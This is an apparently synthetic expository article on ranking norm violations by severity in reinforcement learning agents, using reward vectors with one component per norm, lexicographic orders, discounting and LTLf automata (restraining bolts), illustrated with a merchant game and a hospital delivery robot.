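# Reward vectors in Markov decision processes for ranking norm violations by severity

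## Norms, violations and sequential decisions

An autonomous agent that works among people, such as a delivery robot or a self-driving car, is subject to rules that it can break. Sometimes it cannot follow all of them, and it should then break the least serious one. Researchers have built agents that do this using a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of a series of choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The reward for the agent's behaviour in an ordinary MDP is a single number. To rank violations, researchers replace that number with a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each rule or each level of severity.

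### The Markov decision process

An MDP has four parts. The set of states, S, contains the situations the agent can be in, and each state has a set of available actions, A. A transition function gives the probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

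A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state. The reward for a single step is a poor guide to the quality of a policy, because an action that pays well now may lead somewhere bad. The usual measure is therefore the sum of all the rewards to come, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γ to the power t. The value function of a policy is the expected size of this sum from a given state onward:

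V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], where s₀ = s and π selects every action.

The Q-function, Q^π(s, a), is the same expected sum for an agent that first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. An agent that has the Q-function of an optimal policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state, without planning further ahead.

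An agent that knows the transition probabilities can compute these values in advance, which is called planning. Otherwise, it can estimate the values by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of state s and action a. After action a in state s yields reward r and leads to a new state s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action a′.

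A small game in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) illustrates these symbols. A merchant crosses a map, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market on the far side. It earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 more for each one it unloads at the market. On one short map, it can reach a rock after two steps, a tree after four and the market after ten. A policy that takes the ore and the wood is worth 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰, and a policy that takes only the ore is worth 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰. With γ = 0.9, these are about 143 and 75 points.

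If the designer adds a rule against taking wood from trees but leaves the reward unchanged, the optimal policy breaks the rule. The designer can fix this by adding a penalty at the tree, and on this map any penalty above about 103 points makes obedience the better policy. One penalty is enough when there is one rule and one temptation to break it. This approach runs into difficulties when there are several rules, some more serious than others, and the agent cannot keep them all.

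### How a norm differs from a hard constraint

A norm is a rule about how an agent ought to behave, which the agent can break. A planner under a hard constraint, by contrast, discards every plan that violates the constraint, however slightly, and has no options left if every plan does. In *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) distinguish their method from earlier work on constrained planning by keeping plans that contain violations. They look for the plan whose violations are least severe and, at each level of severity, fewest.

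Neufeld and colleagues describe norms as defining ideal behaviour, which actual behaviour may fail to match, and add that one norm can trigger or override another. Many norms are also conditional. The standard notation for them comes from deontic logic, the branch of symbolic logic that deals with notions such as "obligatory", "permitted" and "forbidden". In this notation, O(p | q) means that p is obligatory whenever q holds. An agent violates the norm exactly when q holds and p does not. If q is false, the agent cannot violate the norm. For example, a driver on a road with no traffic lights cannot break the rule about stopping at red lights.

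Four kinds of norm matter for what follows:

- An obligation requires the agent to bring something about or to keep it so. Example: stop at a red light.
- A prohibition is an obligation that something not be the case. Example: there must be no fence around the cottage.
- A permission, in the narrow sense that Neufeld and colleagues use, is an exception to an obligation or prohibition. Example: drivers must keep to the right-hand lane, but they may leave it to overtake.
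- A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent has broken another obligation. Example: if there is a fence, it must be white.

The fence is a standard example that the logicians Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot took from regulations on the appearance of holiday cottages. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* lists more everyday cases, such as the duty to apologise to a friend one has hurt and the duty to pay a fine on overdue library books. People sometimes neglect their primary duties, and what they do next still matters.

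Logicians have struggled to formalise such obligations, for a reason that bears on the design of agents. Suppose you have promised to help a friend on Friday. You ought to keep the promise. It ought to be that, if you keep it, you do not apologise. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise. You do not keep it. These four statements seem compatible, but in standard deontic logic the first two imply an obligation not to apologise, the last two imply an obligation to apologise, and an axiom rules out having both. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm drew attention to the problem in 1963, and it still has no agreed solution.

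Gasparini and colleagues avoid this problem in planning by building on logics that treat a conditional obligation as a preference between states of affairs. A cottage without a fence is best, a white fence is second best, and a fence of any other colour is worst. No contradiction arises, because the white fence is still a violation, but a better one than a fence of another colour. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, note that any formal language for contrary-to-duty obligations, or for conflicts between norms, needs some tolerance for violation. A model that only distinguishes compliant from forbidden puts white and purple fences in the same class.

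### Why the agent needs to know which violation is worse

An agent may be unable to comply fully with its norms because it lacks the resources or because an action turns out badly even though the plan was sound. It may also have good reason to break one norm now to avoid breaking a more serious one later. Gasparini and colleagues observe that inaction can lead to a violation too, since the world may change in ways that breach a norm unless somebody acts. In the harbour-protection model on which they test their planner, a surveillance drone that intercepts an intruding boat reveals its own position. If no other agent is free to intercept, the drone must violate either the norm to intercept or the norm to stay hidden.

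In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan call a situation a dilemma if obeying one norm means violating another. (MORL is multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the reward is a vector.) If there are no dilemmas, the designer can ask for a policy that minimizes violations of every norm at once. No such policy exists when there are dilemmas, so the agent needs a priority among the norms.

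*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier agent of Neufeld's that counts norm violations. After each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward and, separately, the number of norms it has just violated. It learns one Q-function for the reward and another for the expected number of violations. It then picks the action that is best for its task among those whose expected number of violations stays under a set limit. This usefully keeps the norms apart from the task, but every violation counts as one, whatever its severity. An agent that has to choose between one grave breach and two trivial ones therefore has, as far as the count goes, a reason to commit the grave breach.

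Criminal codes sort offences into grades. In the United States, the broadest division is between felonies, the more serious class, and misdemeanours. Legal scholars call the underlying principle fair labelling. Gasparini and colleagues take it from the criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who holds that the names and subdivisions of offences should "represent fairly the nature and magnitude of the law-breaking". Cornford (2022), in *Beyond Fair Labelling*, argues that the principle should be neither the sole nor the main guide to how the law divides offences. Still, grading is old and widespread, which suggests that a designer could take at least a rough ranking of norms from existing institutions instead of inventing one.

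Ranking violations by severity does not determine how many lesser violations would be as bad as one graver violation. A legal system can treat a felony as worse than a misdemeanour without settling whether it is worse than a thousand misdemeanours. But Gasparini and colleagues understand document classification to mean that revealing one document at a higher level, such as top secret, is always worse than revealing any quantity of material at a lower level, such as secret. This is a much stronger claim than a ranking of single leaks, and their case against fines depends on it.

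### Whether small violations add up to a large one

Computer models often represent the seriousness of a violation by a sanction, usually a fine or some other loss of utility. All the fines then lie on one numerical scale, and the agent adds them up. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*. If the penalty for disclosing a top-secret document is ten times the penalty for disclosing a secret one, ten secret disclosures are exactly as bad as one top-secret disclosure. An agent that minimises its total penalty will be indifferent between the two, and it will disclose the top-secret document to avoid disclosing eleven secret ones. Raising the ratio to a thousand to one only increases the number of secret disclosures at which the agent makes this trade.

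Gasparini and colleagues (2017) call this an additive fallacy. They also argue that any exact figure an agent used would be made up, because the agent has to plan before the event, when it knows only that some violations are worse than others. Courts and employers set sanctions after the event, when they can look at the circumstances.

The two arguments support different conclusions. The practical one shows only that a designer may not know how many secret leaks are as bad as one top-secret leak, not that no such number exists. A designer who doesn't know the number might reasonably leave the question open, whereas a strict ranking settles it by always favouring the graver norm.

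Gasparini and colleagues borrow the fallacy's name from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who used it in 1988 for a different mistake. Brown (2020) explains that mistake in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, using a pair of cases from James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin; another sets out to do so, finds the cousin already drowning, and stands by. Neither seems morally worse, and Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. Kagan objected that this conclusion assumes that a feature of an act adds the same amount of good or bad wherever it occurs. He was concerned with how the features of one act combine, not with how many times an agent may repeat a minor offence.

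Addition itself is not the problem either. Brown shows that if the value of two propositions together were always the sum of their separate values, counting the same proposition twice would give v(X) = 2v(X), so everything would have a value of zero. The error is counting the overlap between propositions twice, and once that is removed, additivity places almost no limit on how one ranks complete outcomes. Schwarz, in *Is value additive?*, goes further and defends the view that the goodness of a thing is always the sum of the goodness of its features, though he grants that this view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

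The 2016 model of Gasparini and colleagues also adds up costs. A state at the highest level of severity costs 1, a state at the next level costs ε, and one at the level below that costs ε², where ε is so small that no number of lower costs ever adds up to a higher one. The objection to "additive" costs therefore applies only where enough small costs will always add up to a large one.

Such a currency may not be a mistake, because there is also a strong intuition that many small wrongs can amount to a large one. A single illegal discharge into a river may do little harm, but a thousand may kill it. Gasparini and colleagues concede that their ranking cannot express this, because it orders only single norms. If one norm outranks each of two others, breaking both of the lesser norms still counts as better than breaking the greater one. They suggest that later research could rank sets of norms.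 Neufeld and colleagues have since moved away from a strict priority, and their 2026 paper adopts what they call a "fuzzy" one. The graver norm generally comes first, but a large improvement on a lesser norm can outweigh a marginal loss on the graver one.

The charge of fallacy is most convincing when the lesser wrong is of a different kind and no number of lesser wrongs adds up to the greater one, as with parking offences and killing. It is least convincing when both norms are meant to prevent the same harm, because enough breaches of the minor norm can then cause the harm that the major one was meant to prevent. Secret and top-secret documents seem closer to the second case, since a thousand secret papers on one weapons programme could easily reveal more than a single top-secret page.

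## A reward vector with one component per norm

A multi-objective MDP records damage to a lawn and injury to a pedestrian in separate entries of its reward vector, whereas an ordinary MDP adds all the consequences of an action into a single number.

### The multi-objective MDP

A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor as an ordinary MDP, but each step yields a reward vector, R = (R₁, …, Rₙ), with one number for each objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines the value of a policy, V^π(s), as the expected discounted sum of these vectors. Entry i of the value vector, V_i^π(s), is the expected discounted sum of R_i alone. The Q-function becomes a vector in the same way. All the entries depend on the same policy, so changing the policy to improve one entry will usually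 change the others too.

Neufeld and colleagues (2025) use a reward vector with the task reward and one violation component for each of N norms. The component for norm i is -1 on any step at which the agent breaks that norm and 0 on every other step. An automaton detects violations by tracking the relevant history.

### Values as counts of violations

Let Xₜ be 1 if the agent breaks norm i at step t, and 0 if it does not. The violation component for norm i then pays -Xₜ at each step, and its value is

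V_i^π(s) = E[ -X₀ - γX₁ - γ²X₂ - … ] = -E[ X₀ + γX₁ + γ²X₂ + … ].

The minus sign moves outside because expectation is linear. The brackets then contain a count of violations in which a violation t steps away is weighted by γ^t. The component's value is therefore the negative of the expected discounted number of violations, and the policy with the highest value has the lowest expected discounted count. This is the proof of Theorem 1 in Neufeld and colleagues. They state the theorem for a policy that is optimal for all the norms at once, but the argument works for each norm separately.

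If the process always ends and γ is 1, the count is the expected number of violations. This doesn't give the probability of a violation, because a value of -0.5 could mean a 50% chance of one violation or a 5% chance of ten.

### A robot carrying medicine

Suppose a robot carries medicine across hospital grounds. It has three norms: do not hit a person (severe), deliver on time (moderate) and keep off the lawn (minor). It can wait until the path is empty, which makes it late. It can cross the lawn, which takes six steps on the grass. Or it can take the path while people are on it, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone. Each trip is short and has a definite end, so the expected violations below are undiscounted.

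| Policy | Hits a person | Delivers late | Steps on the lawn | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawn route | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared path | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Written more compactly, waiting is (0, 1, 0; 0), the lawn route is (0, 0, 6; 6) and the shared path is (0.001, 0, 0; 10). The value vectors are the same, except that each violation count is negated.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if its value is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. The lawn route in the table would dominate a lawn route with eight steps on the grass and a task reward of 5, so the designer could discard the second route without knowing anything about severity. None of the three policies in the table dominates another, because each breaks exactly one norm, a different one in each case, and so does better than either of the others on some norm. All three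 belong to the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates.

The reward vector therefore does not determine what the robot should do. Roijers and colleagues point out that vector values only partially order policies, even from a single starting state, and that choosing among them requires further information about priorities. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) treats that information as a separate function that takes the policies' values and returns a ranking. One of its examples sets a threshold for each component and ranks policies by how many thresholds they meet. If the hospital sets all three norm thresholds at zero violations, each of the robot's policies meets two, so they tie. If it relaxes the first threshold to one collision in 500 trips, the shared path meets all three and ranks first, even though the reward vector is the same.

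The table can still help a person choose a policy. Roijers and colleagues describe a "decision support" setting in which an algorithm discards the policies nobody could reasonably want and people pick from the rest. They argue that people find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs. For example, a hospital manager who cannot say how many steps on the lawn are as bad as a collision may have no trouble choosing a row of the table.

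### One component per norm or one per severity level

The medicine robot has one norm at each level of severity, so it makes no difference whether the designer assigns components to norms or to levels. If the hospital adds a second minor norm, "do not block a doorway", a vector with one component per norm has four violation components, while a vector with one per level still has three. In the second vector, the last component starts at 0 and decreases by 1 for each minor norm the robot breaks at a given step, so it can reach -2.

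The crudest encoding puts every norm into one component. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, trained a Pac-Man agent that must not eat ghosts. A theorem prover checks each action against the whole set of norms, and any violation adds a punishment to a single component, separate from the task reward. Like a plain count of violations, this encoding ignores severity. The medicine robot's totals are 1 for waiting, 6 for the lawn route and 0.001 for the shared path, so minimising the total would select the shared path, the only policy that might injure someone.

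Using one component per severity level avoids this, but the vector no longer shows which norms were violated. A count of six minor violations could mean six steps on the lawn, six blocked doorways or a mixture. The designer also has to treat all violations within a level as equally bad, so one blocked doorway counts the same as one step on the lawn.

Merging norms of equal rank into a single level settles comparisons that their ranking left open. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a rulebook as a set of rules for a self-driving car or other agent, ordered by priority. If two rules r₁ and r₂ have the same rank, the designer may merge them into a single rule a·r₁ + b·r₂, with any positive numbers a and b. A driver that breaks r₁ less and r₂ more than another is neither better nor worse before the merger,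 but afterwards the comparison depends on a and b.

One component per norm preserves this information, but it makes norms of equal severity awkward to handle. Neufeld and colleagues' main method requires a total order over the norms, though they note that an extension could support some partial orders. The hospital would have to rank either doorways or the lawn above the other. If the order is strict and doorways come first, the robot will cross any amount of grass to avoid blocking one doorway, which the hospital may not have intended.

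Extra components can also make computation harder. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, give an upper bound on the number of different value vectors on the Pareto front. For a process without chance or discounting that lasts at most d steps and has whole-number rewards, the bound is (Rd + 1)^(q - 1), where q is the number of components and R is the range of the reward per step. Violation components have R = 1, so over ten steps, three components allow at most 121 value vectors and ten components allow about 2.4 billion. Actual problems may have far fewer, and an algorithm that seeks only one policy does not need the whole front. A designer who wants to see every reasonable option still has a reason to keep the number of reward components small.

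A sensible compromise is to learn a separate value for each norm and add the values within each level when comparing actions. Because expectation is linear, a level's value is exactly the sum of its norms' values, provided all the values are for the same policy. The separate counts cannot be recovered from their sum.

### Degrees of violation

If a component is always 0 or -1, driving 5 km/h over the limit gets the same penalty as driving 50 km/h over it. This matters most when the agent has to break the rule, because once it is speeding it has no reason to slow down unless it can get back under the limit.

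Censi and colleagues let each rule measure the degree of violation, and give three versions of a 45 km/h speed limit. The first is 1 if the car ever exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. The second is the time spent above the limit. The third multiplies that time by the difference between the car's top speed and 45 km/h. A minute at 50 km/h and a minute at 95 km/h both score 1 under the first version and 60 seconds under the second. Under the third, they score 300 and 3,000.

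The third version needs a small change before it can be a component of an MDP's reward, because it depends on the top speed of the whole journey, while an MDP adds up rewards step by step. A car that drives at 50 km/h for 50 seconds and then at 95 km/h for ten seconds scores 3,000, the same as if it had driven at 95 km/h for the full minute. Scoring each second by its own excess speed is simpler and gives 50 × 5 + 10 × 50 = 750. The proof of the violation-count theorem still works, but the component now measures the expected discounted amount of speeding instead of the number of offences.

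Different norms need different measures of violation. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) scores all violations from 0 to 1, where larger scores are worse. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) also uses a scale from 0 to 1, but there 1 means that an objective is completely fulfilled.

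An agent that adds different harms together needs them on comparable scales, which is a serious difficulty. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, call this the objective calibration problem and list it among the main obstacles to the approach. A lexicographic order avoids the part of the problem that involves comparing different components, because measuring collisions in joules or kilojoules does not change which policy has the least collision energy.

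The problem remains within each component. If the designer penalizes each second of speeding in proportion to the excess speed, ten minutes at 5 km/h over the limit are as bad as one minute at 50 km/h over it. If the penalty uses the square of the excess, it takes a hundred minutes at 5 km/h over to be as bad as that one minute. Neither figure follows from the traffic code, so somebody has to choose one. The designer could instead split the norm into grades, with "do not speed" as a minor norm and "do not exceed the limit by more than 30 km/h" as a more serious one. This is closer to how the law grades offences, but severity then jumps at 30 km/h over the limit.

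Measuring violations by degree also makes exact ties rare. Two routes will rarely have exactly the same expected collision energy, so under a strict order the lower-ranked norms would hardly ever affect the choice. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) deals with this by giving each rule a threshold and treating all risks below it as equal.

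### Maximally compliant policies

No ranking is necessary if one policy is best for every norm. Neufeld and colleagues call a policy π* maximally compliant if, for every norm i and every state s,

V_i^π*(s) = max V_i^π(s), where the maximum is over all policies π.

This definition does not include the task reward. Suppose the hospital had a tunnel, with values (0, 0, 0; 4), that let the robot deliver on time without meeting anyone. Taking the tunnel would be maximally compliant even though the lawn route and the shared path both have higher task rewards.

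A maximally compliant policy exists if and only if Condition 1 holds. The condition requires every state to have at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, each considered separately. It is sufficient because a policy that always takes such an action is optimal for each norm. It is necessary because whatever a maximally compliant policy does in a state must be optimal there for every norm.

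The medicine robot fails the condition at the start of its trip:

- To avoid hitting a person, it should wait or take the lawn route.
- To deliver on time, it should take the lawn route or the shared path.
- To keep off the lawn, it should wait or take the shared path.

Any two of these lists share an action, but no action is on all three. A designer who checked the norms only in pairs could therefore miss a dilemma.

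The condition is also demanding because it applies to every state, including those the agent would reach only after a mistake, and because even a small probability of a violation is enough to make it fail. If the robot could take the shared path and break no norm on 999 trips out of 1,000, the expected 0.001 collisions per trip would still be worse than none, so the shared path would not be optimal for the first norm.

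### Suspending and restoring a norm

Having one component per norm lets the designer adjust the reward when norms change. If the groundskeepers let the robot cross the lawn for a week, the designer can ignore the lawn component for that week and keep the others. The lawn route then violates none of the remaining norms, appears on both remaining lists, and becomes maximally compliant. If "keep off the lawn" shared a component with "do not block a doorway", the designer could not drop one without the other.

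Neufeld and colleagues implement this with a switch for each norm, equal to 1 while the norm is in force and 0 otherwise. Their agent chooses actions by a weighted sum of Q-values, and the switch multiplies the term for its norm. They tested the switch on the merchant that gathers wood and ore. The merchant may not take wood, but from step 15 onward a permission lets it do so if it is carrying none. The permission has its own component, with a weight equal and opposite to the prohibition's, so the two cancel while both apply. The trained merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second once the permission was active, and took no more after that.

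Leaving a suspended norm out of the stored Q-values saves a good deal of retraining but does not always produce the best policy. The Q-values give the expected returns if the agent takes one action and then follows its old policy, which was designed for the old norms. Choosing actions by the remaining Q-values cannot do worse than the old policy on the weighted sum of the remaining components, but it may miss a better plan that requires several steps of new behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues say that the designer may have to recalculate the weights after a suspension, but not repeat the more demanding calculation that precedes it.

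A reader commenting on the essay by Smith and colleagues asks whether a vector that the agent eventually combines into one number is anything more than a single complicated objective. The reader answers that, unlike with a single number, a person can inspect the vector and change how the agent combines its entries while the agent is running. Both advantages depend on how the designer divides up the components. For example, a person inspecting the vector learns much less from "six minor violations" than from "six steps on the lawn".

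### How discounting distorts severity

The medicine robot's violations were counted without discounting. A robot in continuous service has no final step, so its undiscounted violation count could grow without limit. Discounting keeps the sums finite, but it also gives later violations less weight, even if they do just as much harm.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the weight of a violation at step 60 is multiplied by 0.95^60, or about 0.046. Suppose the designer gives a severe violation, such as hitting somebody, 20 times the weight of a minor one, such as stepping on the grass. Hitting somebody at step 60 then counts 20 × 0.046 = 0.92, less than the 1 for stepping on the grass now, so the agent will hit somebody at step 60 if that lets it avoid stepping on the grass now.

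*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) gives an example in which a robot's choice depends on the discount factor. A simulated vacuum-cleaning robot finds broken glass on the floor while a person is on the phone in the next room. It can clean up the glass, which would damage the robot and carry a penalty of 200, or it can warn the person, which will probably interrupt the call, and then leave the glass there forever. A dirty floor carries a penalty of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for a permanently dirty floor add up to 1/(1 - 0.99) = 100, and the likely interruption brings the total to 103.96, so the robot gives the warning and leaves the glass. With the same norms and weights but a discount factor of 0.995, the total is about 204, and cleaning up the glass has the lower penalty.

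A lexicographic order solves part of this problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* defines it as comparing policies by their expected discounted reward in the first component, and by the second only if they tie on the first. A late severe violation still counts for more than zero after discounting, so no reduction in minor violations can make up for it. The robot will therefore no longer accept a collision at step 60 in exchange for a clean lawn.

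Ranking the components by severity does not stop discounting from favoring later violations over earlier ones within the same component. Suppose collisions belong to the most serious component, and one route carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision at step 5 while another carries a one-in-a-hundred chance at step 60. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first risk counts as about 0.00077 and the second as about 0.00046, so the agent prefers the route that is ten times as dangerous. By the same arithmetic, 21 collisions at step 60 count less than one collision now.

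Discounting sometimes gives the correct count of violations. Mandow and colleagues recall the standard result that any discounted MDP is equivalent to an undiscounted one with some chance of ending at each step. If the robot had a 5% chance of being switched off for good at every step, the discounted count with a factor of 0.95 would be the true expected number of violations. This justification doesn't apply when a designer chooses 0.95 only to make the algorithm converge.

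Kasenberg and Scheutz call the discounting of future wrongs debatable and consider two alternatives. The designer could plan over a fixed number of steps, but this ignores everything after the last step. In the hospital, a robot that planned one delivery at a time could leave a crate where someone will trip over it tomorrow. The designer could instead minimise the average number of violations per step over an endless future, but then a violation that happens only once, even a fatal collision, has no effect on the average. For tasks that end, such as a single delivery, the simplest remedy is to set the discount factor to 1 and make each episode long enough to include the harm that the norms are meant to prevent.

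## Turning a norm into a component of the reward

A violation component is -1 at the step when the agent breaks the corresponding norm, so the designer needs a way to detect violations. This is easy for "do not hit a person", because the current state and action are enough to detect a violation, but harder for a norm that depends on what the agent did earlier.

### Norms that depend on the past

Suppose the merchant in the trading game must visit the market before sunset, and the sun sets while it is on the road. The merchant has kept the norm if it has already been to the market and broken it otherwise. The state can be the same in both cases, with the merchant on the same square at the same hour. Since the reward R(s, a) depends only on the state and the action, a penalty for being on that square at sunset would also punish merchants that complied, while having no penalty would leave violations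 unpunished.

For a single norm, the designer could add a note to the state recording whether the agent has visited the market. But the designer would have to invent a suitable note for every norm and work out when to change it. Neufeld and colleagues derive these notes mechanically from logical formulas. Their method adapts the restraining bolt, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after the Star Wars device that keeps droids obedient. The original bolt rewards an agent for satisfying a formula, while their version, the normative restraining bolt, punishes it for satisfying a formula that describes a violation.

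The method starts from a labelling function, L, which lists the basic facts that hold at each step, such as at_market or sundown. A run of the agent then becomes a trace, a sequence of these lists. The lists can include the agent's actions, because many norms forbid an action regardless of its result.

Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) is a language for describing traces that end, as a game or a delivery does. It adds operators for time to the usual "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). Three of them matter here:

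- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step.
- □p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("p until q"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

### Violation specifications

A designer can turn a norm into a component of the reward by writing an LTLf formula describing the events that violate it and attaching a penalty to those events. An LTLf formula can describe what happens on a trace but not what ought to happen, so no formula faithfully expresses "it is obligatory that p". Neufeld and colleagues take the idea of representing obligations through penalties from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligation in terms of the sanction for failing to meet it.

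In the formulas below, β is the condition that triggers the norm, α is what the norm requires, and δ is a deadline.

| Type of norm | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual obligation: α whenever β | ◇(β ∧ ¬α) | At some step β holds and α does not. |
| Maintenance obligation: once β holds, keep α true until δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)) | After β, α fails at a step that no deadline has preceded. |
| Achievement obligation: once β holds, bring about α before δ | ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)) | After β, the deadline arrives and α has not yet held. |
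| Permission: an exception, under the further condition β₂, to the obligation "α whenever β" | ◇(¬α ∧ β ∧ β₂) | The agent makes use of the exception. |

Stopping at a red light is a punctual obligation. Keeping the headlights on from dusk until dawn is a maintenance obligation. The merchant's trip to the market is an achievement obligation, with the violation specification

◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)).

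Under this formula, reaching the market at the step when the sun sets is too late, because "until" only concerns the steps before sunset. But if the game ends before sunset, the merchant has not broken the norm, even if it never reached the market.

A permission needs its own formula because the violation specification of the original norm doesn't mention the exception. A second component has to cancel the penalty, as with the merchant's permission to take wood, and this works only if the agent adds the components. An agent that compared them one at a time, as under a lexicographic order, would still count the permitted act as a violation of the prohibition. The designer could instead write the exception into the prohibition, as "do not take wood while carrying some", but could then no longer switch the permission on and off separately.

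Either way, somebody has to foresee the exception. In *Built to Behave*, Tulcan (2026) proposes an extension for unforeseen cases that lets an agent break a norm when the human values behind the norm justify breaking it.

### From formula to automaton

A deterministic finite automaton has a fixed set of states, one of them initial and some of them final, and a table of transitions. At each step it reads the current labels and moves to the state that the table gives for those labels and its current state. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that any LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton of this kind, which finishes in a final state exactly when the trace satisfies the formula.

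Three states are enough for the market norm:

- Idle, the initial state. The merchant has no visit outstanding. The automaton moves to Pending when the merchant is at home in daylight.
- Pending. The merchant has been at home and has not yet reached the market. The automaton moves back to Idle if the merchant reaches the market in daylight, and to Broken if the sun sets.
- Broken, the final state. The merchant has violated the norm.

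The table below shows a merchant over two short days. The merchant dawdles on the first day and reaches the market in time on the second.

| Step | What happens | Labels | Automaton before | Automaton after | Component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leaves home | at_home | Idle | Pending | 0 |
| 1 | Walks along the road | none | Pending | Pending | 0 |
| 2 | Is on the road at sunset | sundown | Pending | Broken, reset to Idle | -1 |
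| 3 | Leaves home the next morning | at_home | Idle | Pending | 0 |
| 4 | Reaches the market | at_market | Pending | Idle | 0 |
| 5 | Is on the road at sunset | sundown | Idle | Idle | 0 |

Steps 2 and 5 have identical labels, but the component gives a reward of -1 at step 2 and 0 at step 5. The rewards differ only because the automaton is in a different state at each step.

Writing out a trace also helps to catch mistakes in a formula. If the merchant had been home by step 5, the labels at_home and sundown would have held together. Coming home in the evening after a successful day at the market would then have violated the norm, because the formula's trigger and deadline would have held at the same step. This problem does not arise in the 2024 version of the game, where the merchant cannot turn back, but it would in a game that lasted several days.

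### Resetting after a violation

Without the reset at step 2, the automaton would stay in Broken permanently, because "at some point the merchant missed the market" remains true whatever the merchant does afterwards. The component would be -1 at every step from 2 to 5, for a total of -4, and the merchant would gain nothing by being punctual on the second day.

In their 2024 paper, Neufeld and colleagues added the reset as a separate mechanism. A year later, they built it into the definition of the decision process. When an automaton for a punctual or achievement obligation is about to enter a final state, the reward component is -1 and the automaton returns to its initial state.

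A maintenance obligation needs a different reset because it stays in force after a violation. Suppose a delivery robot turns its headlights off for two steps at night. If the automaton returned to its initial state after the first step without headlights, it would have no record that dusk had fallen, and the second would go unpunished. The automaton therefore returns to the state it was in just before the violation, and each step without headlights gives a reward of -1.

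This rule has a gap. If the headlights are already off when dusk falls, the state just before the violation is the initial state. The automaton returns to that state, and the robot can drive without lights for the rest of the night for a total penalty of -1. The designer can close the gap by using a trigger that stays true all night, such as "it is dark", instead of one that is true only at dusk.

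### The extended MDP

The last step is to run the automata alongside the original MDP. A state of the extended MDP is a list (q₁, …, q_N, s), where s is a state of the original MDP and qᵢ is the current state of the automaton for norm i. The agent has the same actions as before. After action a, the environment moves from s to s′ with the original probability Pr(s, a, s′), and each automaton makes the move determined by its table and reset rule. Component i of the reward is -1 if the labels would take automaton i into a final state, and 0 otherwise. The task reward does not change.

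The merchant on the road at sunset is now in one of two states, (Pending, road at sunset) or (Idle, road at sunset), so the reward function can treat them differently. *Do It for HER* (2026) points out that rewards in such a product are Markovian because the automaton's state contains the necessary information about the past. Ordinary Q-learning therefore works on the extended MDP, and the agent does not need to know the transition probabilities in advance.

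Looking up a value in a table is also fast. The theorem prover that Neufeld used for an earlier Pac-Man agent has to derive a conclusion about the agent's action at each step of training. Neufeld and colleagues later called that technique computationally demanding and noted that it neglects norms involving time. However, the prover can reason with definitions of the form "A counts as B", so a designer can forbid an abstract type of conduct and define separately which actions belong to it. With automata, the labelling function must already contain those definitions.

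### Why compliance earns nothing

Rewarding an agent for keeping its norms, rather than punishing it for breaking them, can give it a reason to prolong the game. The original restraining bolt would reward compliance with a specification such as □(at_tree → ¬extract) for the ban on taking wood. A merchant that is nowhere near a tree also satisfies this formula, so it would collect the reward at every step and could earn more in a longer game.

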